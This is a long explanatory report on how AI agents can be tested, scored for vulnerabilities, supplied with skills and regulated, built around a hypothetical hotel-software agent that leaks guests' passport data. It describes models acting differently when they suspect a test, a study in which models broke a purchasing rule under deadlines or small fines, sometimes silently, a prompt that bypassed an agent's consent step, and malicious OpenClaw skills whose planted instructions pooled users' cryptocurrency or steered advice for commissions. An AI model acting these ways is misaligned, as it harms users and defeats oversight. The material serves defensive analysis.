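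For the SP 800-61 update, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The deletion of PocketOS's database would belong in Part B, which NIST has not committed to writing. NIST may also revise its guides to log management (SP 800-92) and to sharing threat information (SP 800-150), and it plans a standing group in which organisations can compare incidents. None of this has a deadline, according to MeriTalk.

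Other companies hold some of the missing evidence, and new guidance alone won't recover it. Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each have part of the record, so participants called for contracts to cover incident notices, audit rights and the preservation of evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. A firm of sixty people has little power to negotiate such terms with a large model provider, but it can ask how long the provider keeps the text of each exchange and save its own copy of everything the harness sends and receives.

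## Can agents be tested, certified and patched like software?

The hotel-software firm runs several thousand automatic tests before each release of its booking system. If version 4.2 gets a checkout date right on Monday, it will get the same date right on Friday, because the same code gives the same result for the same input. The maintenance agent can give different results for the same input, so the firm can't rely on tests, certificates and security updates for the agent as it does for the booking system.

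### Versions, certificates and numbers

A software test result applies to one version. When developers change the code, they rerun the tests and can compare the old and new versions line by line to see what might have broken. Certification adds an outsider's judgement. Auditors for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate visit only periodically, but the result stays useful between visits because a firm's systems rarely change unless somebody changes them.

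Nobody finds every flaw before release, so the industry also keeps track of flaws that turn up later. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each one a number so that researchers, software makers and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. Its list held about 327,000 records by April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

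The process worked well for a flaw in OpenClaw, the agent program in the gym case. A malicious link could make OpenClaw's control page connect to an attacker's server and send it the token that controls the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported that version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, fixed the problem. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), came out two days later and lists every earlier version as affected. Users only had to compare two version numbers to find out whether they were at risk.

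The record also gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Part of the score reflects how easy the attack is, including whether it works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. The rest reflects how much the attack can damage the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the system. For this flaw the two parts are 2.84 and 5.87, which CVSS adds and rounds up to 8.8.

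### What a test of an agent leaves out

Suppose the firm tests the maintenance agent on 200 old tickets in March, and it handles them all correctly. The agent may still act differently on the same tickets in April. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the other text it receives, and changes in its environment.

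The provider may also have replaced the model. A harness usually requests a model by name, and the provider decides which version that name refers to. Many providers offer dated versions that stay the same, and the firm should use one if it can. But providers eventually retire old versions, and switching to a new one can change how the agent handles any ticket. Developers can't read a new model to see what changed, as they can with a software patch, so the firm has to run all its tests again.

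The agent's notes change too. Tests usually start with an agent that has no history, whereas the live agent has months of saved notes, some of which a hostile ticket may have influenced. Chu warns that one planted document can affect an unrelated task weeks later. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 tests for attacks that build up over several sessions.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out. If a model is more careful during tests, the results will overstate how careful it is in real use. Models can also mistake real systems for tests, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it treated a real package store as part of an exercise. The firm can make its tests more realistic by using copies of real tickets and the agent's real notes, but the model may still notice that it is being tested.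 The agencies recommend testing throughout an agent's development, with different levels of autonomy, at different times, and with and without other agents present.

### Twelve models and one purchasing rule

Tests can also miss failures that appear only under ordinary office pressure. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play Penny, a purchasing assistant in an invented company's Slack chat. They chose a chat setting partly to make the models less likely to suspect a test. An employee asked Penny to pick a toner cartridge supplier. Three suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered within three days. The other two charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week, but only they held ISO 14001, an environmental certificate.

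Penny's standing instructions included a state regulation on purchases above $1,000, and the researchers counted an answer as compliant if Penny chose a certified supplier. They worded the rule as a command, as a neutral statement, or as optional. They also varied the information Penny had about fines, from no mention of a fine to a large and likely one. Each model answered 25 times under each combination. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

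The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier. The last two columns use the neutral wording and a small fine.

| Model | Command | Command, small fine | Neutral wording | With a deadline | With a deadline and an order to obey the law whatever users ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 9% | 45% |
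| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 0% | 8% |

Ten of the twelve models complied every time when the rule was a command and nothing else interfered, so an assessor who tested only that case would have passed all ten.

Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the command less often once the instructions mentioned a small fine of $2,400. The instructions called an audit "unlikely but possible", which the researchers treated as a one-in-five chance. The expected cost of disobeying was therefore $480, while the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the fine was large and likely, the model complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance under the small fine to a study of daycare centres, in which more parents came late after the centres introduced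 a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

News that a similar company had been fined also raised Grok's compliance under a small fine from 8% to 92%. A board policy that put cost first lowered compliance to between 0% and 4% in five of the models. The deadline had the strongest effect, lowering compliance to 9% or below in all twelve models.

Some of these results look worse than they are. The optional wording allowed Penny to use any supplier, so the overall percentages count some permitted choices as violations. The deadline test used the neutral wording, and the certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver, so a human buyer in a hurry might well have made the same choice. With 25 runs, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points. None of the twelve models is among the strongest now available.

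Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that a company has to measure compliance for the model it plans to use and then monitor every transaction. They also recommend sending rushed requests to a person. Reading the agent's explanations would help, since 96% of the violations mentioned the rule. The rest did not, and some of the most compliant models had the largest share of these silent violations.

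### A 1% failure rate over a week

Even a good test can miss a rare failure. Suppose the maintenance agent has an independent 1% chance of mishandling each ticket, for example by attaching another hotel's document to its reply. The chance of at least one failure in *n* tickets is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Tickets | What it corresponds to | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A single ticket | 1% |
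| 20 | One day's work | 18% |
| 25 | An auditor's sample | 22% |
| 100 | One working week | 63% |
| 300 | Three working weeks | 95% |

Over a year of 250 working days, the agent would handle 5,000 tickets and mishandle about 50 of them. An auditor who picked 25 tickets at random would have a 78% chance of finding no failures. A sample of about 300 would be much more likely to include one, but the auditor would still have to recognise it, and the support desk's log of the Porto reply looked normal. If the provider replaced the model in June, about half of the sample would come from a model the firm no longer uses.

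Testing a sample once a year suits controls that work the same way each time. If a manager has to sign a form for each new account, 25 signed forms are fair evidence that the rest were signed too. An agent may not act the same way each time, so the firm would do better to have ordinary software check every reply.

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, and an agent's failures often aren't. Suppose the agent leaks a document whenever a hotel asks about other hotels, and only then, and that this happens in one ticket in a hundred. The average failure rate is still 1%, but one hotel that keeps asking could cause ten leaks in an afternoon, followed by months without any. When failures cluster like this, the chance of at least one in a given week is below 63%, but a week that has one tends to have more.

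The US government's hijacking test shows a similar pattern. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time when given 25 tries, but if each try had been independent, the one-try success rate would have produced a figure of almost 100%. Presumably the attack almost never worked on at least one of the five tasks and worked almost immediately on others.

An attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed with every attempt. An instruction planted in the agent's notes can affect every later ticket the agent handles. A new model may raise the failure rate on the same day for every agent that runs on it.

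### Why numbers suit a harness better than a model

CVE numbers work for flaws in a harness, even when the attack arrives as text. One record in the vulnerability database GCVE describes a flaw in a set of ready-made agent tools from Amazon. A crafted prompt could bypass the step that asks a person for consent before the agent runs code. That step is ordinary software, so Amazon could fix it, and users only need to upgrade to version 0.8.5.

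A model's tendency to follow planted text is harder to record as a CVE than an ordinary software flaw. A CVE record lists the affected versions and usually the one that fixes the flaw, but every current model can be misled to some degree, and there is no fixed version to install. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and that assigning one to a weakness common to all models would give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA would make an exception for a model deliberately sabotaged during training, because that damage is specific to one set of files.

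NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it has an interest in keeping them off the CVE list. But a working group of the CVE programme reached a similar view, telling the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

The argument is sound on numbering, but it leaves buyers without useful information. In the Gray Swan competition, the weakest model was about 17 times as easy to mislead as the strongest. A hotel-software firm choosing a model would want to know about that difference, but a list that marks each version only as affected or unaffected can't show it.

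Company policies leave further gaps. OpenAI (2025) doesn't assign CVE numbers to model behaviour such as hallucinations or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), or generally to flaws on its own servers. The second exclusion makes some sense, because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs a server. But a customer investigating a leak in October might want to know whether the service had a flaw in September, and the CVE list may not help.

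Severity scores have similar limits. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) notes that CVSS 3.1 has no way to describe an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls, or an attack that runs up a customer's bill. Analysts have to choose the nearest available options, so quite different attacks get similar scores. CVSS 4.0 handles some of this better. Scores also vary with who assigns them, as the two ratings of EchoLeak show.

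*SkillVetBench* (2026) tested CVSS 4.0 severity scores on skills, downloadable add-ons that teach an agent to do a task. Skills that exposed data averaged 1.84, and those with supply-chain problems averaged 2.30. Both count as low severity, although an AI reviewer flagged such skills as suspicious. The scores were low because the danger lay in the skills' written instructions, or in what the skills would fetch later, rather than in a flaw in their code. The paper promotes its own scoring method, which creates an incentive to highlight cases where CVSS does badly, but the explanation is convincing.

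CVSS lets a company adjust a score to its own circumstances, such as how much access its agent has, but this works only if the company knows what the agent can reach. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, is developing a separate severity score for agents, which reached version 0.8 in March 2026.

Even a good score isn't enough to decide which flaw to repair first. Speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that companies also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and whether their systems are exposed to it. One speaker added that records should show how flaws combine.

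### Instructions in the supply chain

A firm that buys software also takes on the flaws in the software's components. A software bill of materials lists those components and their versions, so when a flaw appears in one, the firm can check whether it is affected. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to refer to the US guidance on such lists when they buy agents, and to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions.

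Agents also depend on components that influence their behavior through text. Chu notes that a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions. The agencies say descriptions can cause trouble even without hidden instructions, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They also warn of attackers who publish tools under names similar to genuine ones.

Skills rely on text even more. A typical skill is a folder with a text file that tells the agent how to do a task, and sometimes scripts for it to run. The harness adds the text to the model's input. A bill of materials might record the skill's name and version, but it wouldn't show an instruction in the text to send the agent's saved passwords to a stranger.

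### OpenClaw and its skills

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It connects a model to the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, so people who couldn't program could use it. About 60,000 people starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub within four days in late January, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). At that point it had no security response team, and nobody had to review a skill before it appeared on ClawHub, the project's public store.

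Attackers quickly began publishing malicious skills. Researchers found more than 230 between 27 January and 1 February, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Many posed as cryptocurrency trading tools or social media managers, with convincing documentation that led users to install malware. Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (2026) reports that the security company Koi then checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), and attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign. Li and colleagues put the later total at 1,184.

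Carelessly written skills, whose authors may have meant no harm, were a separate problem. TechInformed reported that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found that 283, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed credentials.

In the same week, OpenClaw had a flaw in its code and many harmful skills in its store. The flaw got a number, a score and a fixed version. OpenClaw could only remove the skills from the store, which didn't necessarily help people who had already installed them. Some skills had also set up scheduled jobs that kept running after the user deleted the skill, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

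In early February, OpenClaw announced that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal would check every skill on ClawHub. The store would block skills classed as malicious, flag suspicious ones, and rescan every skill daily. VirusTotal (2026) explained that an AI model reads the whole skill, including its instructions, and summarises what it does. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet", because malicious plain-language instructions don't match any known virus.

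Unit 42 found five malicious skills still available on ClawHub between February and May 2026. Two installed password-stealing software on Macs. Another contained similar malware followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't show how often the scans miss malicious skills. Its parent company also sells products that protect against such skills.

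The remaining two contained no ordinary malware. One had instructions for agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a scheme to push up the price of a new token. The other, called money-radar, was presented as a tool for comparing banks and brokers. The agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, then recommend those products using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill.

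Money-radar is a difficult case for any approval process. The hotel-software firm could read the skill, approve it, keep its own copy and check every day that the copy was unchanged, and the agent's advice could still change overnight. Chu proposes a bill of materials designed for agents, but a list that the agent downloads afresh each time wouldn't appear in any inventory of installed components. Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's outside connections with those in its documentation. The firm could also have the harness block unapproved addresses, which would stop money-radar from fetching its list. Blocking wouldn't help with approved addresses whose content later changes, such as the maintenance agent's own support desk.

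## What does the law require of organisations that deploy agents?

No test or certificate can guarantee how an agent will behave, so a firm that deploys one needs to know its legal duties to others when something goes wrong. NIST's ten tenets, the Five Eyes guidance and the October 2026 practices on control incidents are all voluntary. Few of the binding rules mention agents. Most cover organisations that hold personal data, run important services or sell software, and they generally apply whether a person, a script or an agent caused the problem.

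Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal force. A hotel chain can write ISO/IEC 27001 into a contract, for example. Ohio gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. A company could arguably qualify for that defence while giving little thought to its agents, because the framework has no controls specific to AI.

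Suppose the hotel-software firm is based in Belgium, serves 300 hotels and has some customers in the United States.

| Law | Whom it binds | Does it reach the maintenance agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Yes, but lightly, because the agent is not high-risk |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Yes. Tickets and bookings contain guests' details |
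| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Probably, because hosted software can count as a cloud service |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | No, but it would reach a bank's agent |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices for the EU market | Not the agent itself, but possibly the software it writes |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most US businesses, and some foreign ones | Yes, where the firm's conduct affects US consumers |

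### Is an agent high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. Its text is fairly clear that a system is high-risk because of its intended use, and no provision makes agents high-risk as such. Published surveys nevertheless disagree about whether agents are high-risk. *Trustworthy Agentic AI: Failure Modes, Mitigation Strategies, and a Lifecycle Framework* (2026) notes that the Act still has no category for agents after its amendment in July 2026.

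Article 6 gives two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers products such as medical devices, and their safety components, that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including recruitment, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Annex III list is exhaustive. Having a person approve decisions does not take a system off the list. Splitting the work between several agents does not either, because the Commission would judge linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

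Fixing software faults is not on the list. The nearest entry covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure. Under the Commission's draft, this entry applies only if the component protects against physical harm or damage and a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. The draft gives managing trouble tickets as an example that falls outside the entry.

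The maintenance agent is therefore not high-risk, although it can replace the software on 300 hotels' live systems. It probably would be high-risk if the firm also let it assign tickets to engineers based on how fast each one had worked, because Annex III includes allocating tasks based on individual behaviour. That distinction makes sense in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, but it makes the high-risk label a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do to a company's systems.

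Agents bought off the shelf are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes those uses. An agent advertised for any office task could therefore be high-risk even for a buyer who uses it only on tickets. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, welcome this clarification because it had been unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class by describing its product carefully. However, the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

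The firm may also have more duties than it expects. Because it built its agent from a rented model and a harness for its own use, it is probably the system's provider as well as its deployer. Under Article 25, a company that buys an ordinary agent and uses it for an Annex III purpose also becomes its provider.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine types by what they do and lists the laws each type triggers. The maintenance agent fits the customer service, coding and IT operations types. The main AI Act duty that applies to it today comes from Article 50, which since August 2026 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The agent's replies to hotels therefore need a notice that they come from an AI system.

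### What Articles 14 and 15 would add

An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but its provider does not have to meet the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 for Annex III uses. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

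The new dates are fixed, so late standards will not delay them again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A recruitment agent that goes live in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. But agents change often, and it is unclear whether replacing the model would count as a significant design change.

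Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight has to fit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so the Article does not require approval of every step. Having people approve a stream of prompts without reading them would be a poor way to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

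Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, which is easier to find for a checkout date than for the quality of a repair. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single decision is plainly correct because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They think robustness, meaning resilience to errors and unexpected conditions, comes closest to what matters for agents.

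The cybersecurity part of Article 15 covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's behaviour, including inputs designed to make a model err. That wording plausibly covers prompt injection, though the Act does not name it. Since no current model resists every injection, a provider would have to rely heavily on limits outside the model. Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion about privileges, giving the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not send or delete them.

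Nannini and colleagues also argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. But a provider can trace a good deal if it uses a fixed, dated version of the model, keeps copies of the agent's notes and records each change to its tools. They advise providers to start with an inventory of everything the agent can do, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, which would also be useful to the hotel-software firm.

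Providers of general-purpose models have their own duties. They have had to document their models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to assessing risks such as loss of control and cyber attacks. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, note that the Code covers harm that arises only when agents interact, but gives no guidance on preventing it. If a hotel chain's agent and the maintenance agent misled each other, it would be unclear whether either model's provider had any responsibility.

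### EU security laws that already apply

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the most important law for the firm. For guest records, each hotel is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the firm is the processor, which handles the data on the hotel's behalf. Article 32 requires both to have security appropriate to the risk. A two-year-old deployment key that also exposes the database password would be hard to defend as appropriate, although the article doesn't mention deployment keys.

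Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to ensure that any "natural person" with access to personal data uses it only as the controller instructs. An agent is not a natural person, but this gap does little harm because the general security duty covers agents anyway. The firm is more likely to breach Article 28, which requires a processor to get the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor. A company that runs a model on tickets containing guests' details will usually be a processor, and an engineer who tried out an agent on a laptop may well not have asked the 300 hotels for authorisation first.

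The NIS2 Directive (2022) takes effect through national laws and covers sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, generally for organisations with at least about 50 employees. Its definition of cloud services can include hosted software, so a firm of sixty people that hosts a booking system is probably covered. The firm must manage security risks, including through access control, supplier security and incident handling, and its managers must approve and oversee these measures. The duties cover all of the firm's systems, so it cannot exclude an AI agent on the grounds that the agent is experimental.

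DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. A bank with a similar maintenance agent would have to cover the agent in its risk management and testing, and include specified terms in its contracts with outside technology providers. The bank would also have to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

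The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that companies place on the EU market. It does not cover an agent that a firm keeps for its own use, and it mostly excludes purely hosted services. But if the hotel-software firm supplies an app for tablets at the front desk, the Act covers the app and any online processing it needs to work. The firm is then responsible for the app's security, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents affecting their products and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

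### The United States

No federal statute deals specifically with AI agents. The nearest thing to a general rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Deception includes breaking a promise about security. If a company tells customers that it strictly limits access to their data and then gives an agent access to all of it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could call the promise deceptive.

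An old FTC case suggests how the law would apply if an agent leaked data without an attacker. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly wrote a program to email subscribers to a reminder service for users of Prozac, an antidepressant. The message showed all 669 addresses to every recipient. The FTC alleged that Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee or tested the program, which made its privacy promises deceptive. Lilly settled and agreed to set up a security programme. The same argument would apply to a company that gave an untested agent a mailing list. But the FTC usually acts only after the harm, and generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5.

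Duties to report incidents are spread across many laws. Every US state has a law on notifying people about data breaches, and hospitals and banks have their own rules. Listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has said that accidental data exposure can qualify. A 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report, a deadline that takes effect through a rule from CISA.

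The newest state AI laws bind model developers much more than the companies that use their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. A firm that rents a model is not a frontier developer under either law. Colorado's 2024 AI law puts duties on deployers, but it concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, and legislators postponed it before it took effect.

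### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and train the staff who use it. Most of this advice is close to the Five Eyes guidance, and the framework is also voluntary.

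The binding rule in Singapore is the general data protection law, which requires an organisation to notify the regulator within three days of concluding that a breach affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause significant harm. China's cyberspace regulator had issued rules for "intelligent agents" by June 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

### The Porto screenshot as a legal case

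The maintenance agent sent Leeds the screenshot with forty Porto guests' passport numbers. Under the GDPR this is a personal data breach, even though nobody attacked the firm or told the agent to send it, because the definition includes accidental as well as unlawful disclosure. Suppose a manager in Porto learns of the leak at 9:00 on a Monday and immediately phones the firm.

| Who must act | Whom they tell | By when |
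| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm, as processor | The Porto hotel, and any other hotel whose data the agent leaked | Without undue delay after learning of each leak |
| The Porto hotel, as controller | Portugal's data protection authority | Thursday at 9:00 (72 hours), unless a risk to the guests is unlikely |
| The Porto hotel | The forty guests | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| The firm, under NIS2 | Belgium's cybersecurity authority | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later, but only if the incident is significant |

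The Porto hotel should report the breach to the authority because it involves passport numbers. If the Leeds hotel can be trusted and confirms that it has deleted the image, the risk may not be high enough to require telling the guests too. The Porto hotel can report in stages, which helps because the firm may need weeks to work out why the agent attached the screenshot, if it ever does. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

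The firm's duty to report under NIS2 depends on the cause. EU rules for cloud providers treat an accidental compromise of data as significant if it affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU, or more than a million of them. If all 300 hotels were in the EU, at least 16 would have to be affected, and only one has lost data so far. No such threshold applies if the firm suspects malice, so even a hostile ticket that extracted three invoices would probably count. The firm may not know the cause within 24 hours, so it would be sensible to send an early warning whenever it cannot rule out an attack.

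The AI Act requires no report here, because the agent is not high-risk. When the high-risk rules apply, providers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. The draft guidance on those reports considers only single failures by single agents, which Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* calls a worrying loophole. US agencies' voluntary October practices would encourage a report if the leak counted as a control incident.

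If the hotel were in San Diego and the guests lived in California, California law would apply instead. It treats a name with a passport number as personal information and covers data that an unauthorised person has acquired. The firm would have to tell the hotel immediately, and the hotel would have 30 days to tell the guests. The hotel would have to notify the state's attorney general only if more than 500 California residents were affected.

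### Who pays for the leak?

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the guests can claim compensation from the Porto hotel, the firm or both. In a 2024 case, staff at a German electronics shop mistakenly gave one customer's paperwork to another and recovered it within half an hour. The Court of Justice held that the mistake did not by itself prove that the shop's security was inadequate. It also held that fear of misuse is not enough for compensation if the recipient demonstrably never looked at the data. In Leeds, the recipient presumably opened the image, since it answered their question.

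In another 2024 judgment, the Court held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by claiming that someone under its authority failed to follow instructions. The same would presumably apply to a firm that claims its AI agent ignored instructions.

The hotel-software firm is in the weakest position. As a processor, it is liable if it breaches its own duties, which include security. It never limited the agent's searches to the hotel making the request, so it would find it hard to show that its security was appropriate. A regulator could also fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although a first leak affecting forty people would normally lead to far less.

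The maker of the support desk carried out valid requests from an account that the firm had authorised. If its product offered only a "read all tickets" permission, the firm could complain, but the firm knew this when it connected the agent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of personal files. A privacy breach alone does not qualify, so the guests couldn't use the directive against the support desk's maker or the model provider.

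The model provider did not decide which tickets the agent could read. If the provider processed the tickets on the firm's behalf, the firm remains fully liable to the hotels if the provider fails to meet its data protection duties. The firm could try to recover its costs under its contract with the provider, but such contracts usually cap liability and include a warning that outputs may be wrong. The firm would have a better claim if the provider had broken a specific promise, for instance by replacing a dated model version it had agreed to keep unchanged.

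## Do agents need new frameworks, or existing ones properly applied?

The GDPR requires appropriate security but gives only a few examples, such as encryption and regular testing. A regulator judging the hotel-software firm would therefore probably compare its practices with recognised frameworks. That comparison makes sense only if following the frameworks would have kept the maintenance agent safe, and specialists disagree about whether it would.

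### The case for established controls

In its August 2026 post on agent identity, NIST attributes most of the problems to habits that security staff have opposed for years, such as sharing passwords and leaving keys valid indefinitely. It expects future agent protocols to build on today's identity standards. It suggests that the most important thing an organisation can do may be to compare its own identity practices honestly with those standards.

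Existing access controls can work for agents if systems outside the model enforce the limits. An agent can damage a database only by sending it a request, and the database checks the credential regardless of who or what is using it. A credential without permission to delete therefore prevents an agent from deleting data, just as it would a script or a careless employee, and nobody has to predict what the model will do. According to NIST, the means to narrow access already exist, including tokens that expire quickly and work with only one service. Companies often skip them because a long-lived key is the fastest way to get a demo running.

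The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend handling AI security within established frameworks rather than separately, because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. A firm of sixty people may have one person responsible for security, and a separate AI framework would give that person two sets of rules for the same servers.

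*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), which covers agents that escape their operators' control, is a fair test of how well existing guidance applies to agents. Its opening practice has ten technical measures. The agencies link eight of them to specific outcomes in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and a ninth to NIST's incident guide. The tenth, giving agents instructions that state the scope and limits of their task, has no such link. Software that runs fixed code did not need these instructions.

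The measures match the framework less closely than that count suggests. One of the eight is to design controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies link this to the framework's outcomes on assessing risk, but I doubt many companies' risk assessments had treated their own software as a likely intruder. The agencies also write that control incidents raise considerations "beyond established cybersecurity best practice", because agents act autonomously and may not behave the same way twice.

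### The case for a structural gap

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compared 18 frameworks with the list of AI risks that their auditing company, Eticas, uses. One category on the list covers risks specific to agents, and the table shows how well some of the frameworks match it.

| Framework | Date | Match with agent risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Weak |
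| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | 2023 | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | May 2024 | None |
| AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks from regulations and company policies | 2024 | Strong |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 (in force) | Weak |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | None |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents | 2025 | Strong |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Strong |

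Galdon Clavell and colleagues date the emergence of agents to late 2024. Agents became a common way to deploy AI in roughly eighteen months, while laws and international standards take years to negotiate, so every binding framework in the comparison predates agents or appeared alongside them. The researchers call this a structural gap and expect audits of agents against the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 to be incomplete.

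The frameworks' publication dates don't fully support this argument. China's framework appeared well after agents did but has no match in the agent category. AIR 2024 came before agents and has a strong match, although Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that all the frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later. Their agent category also leaves out some of the main dangers, including tool misuse, poisoned memory and unsafe code execution. They place these under security, where 11 of the 18 frameworks have a strong match, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison covers only AI frameworks, so it can't show whether the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 have the same gap. Eticas sells AI audits, as the paper discloses.

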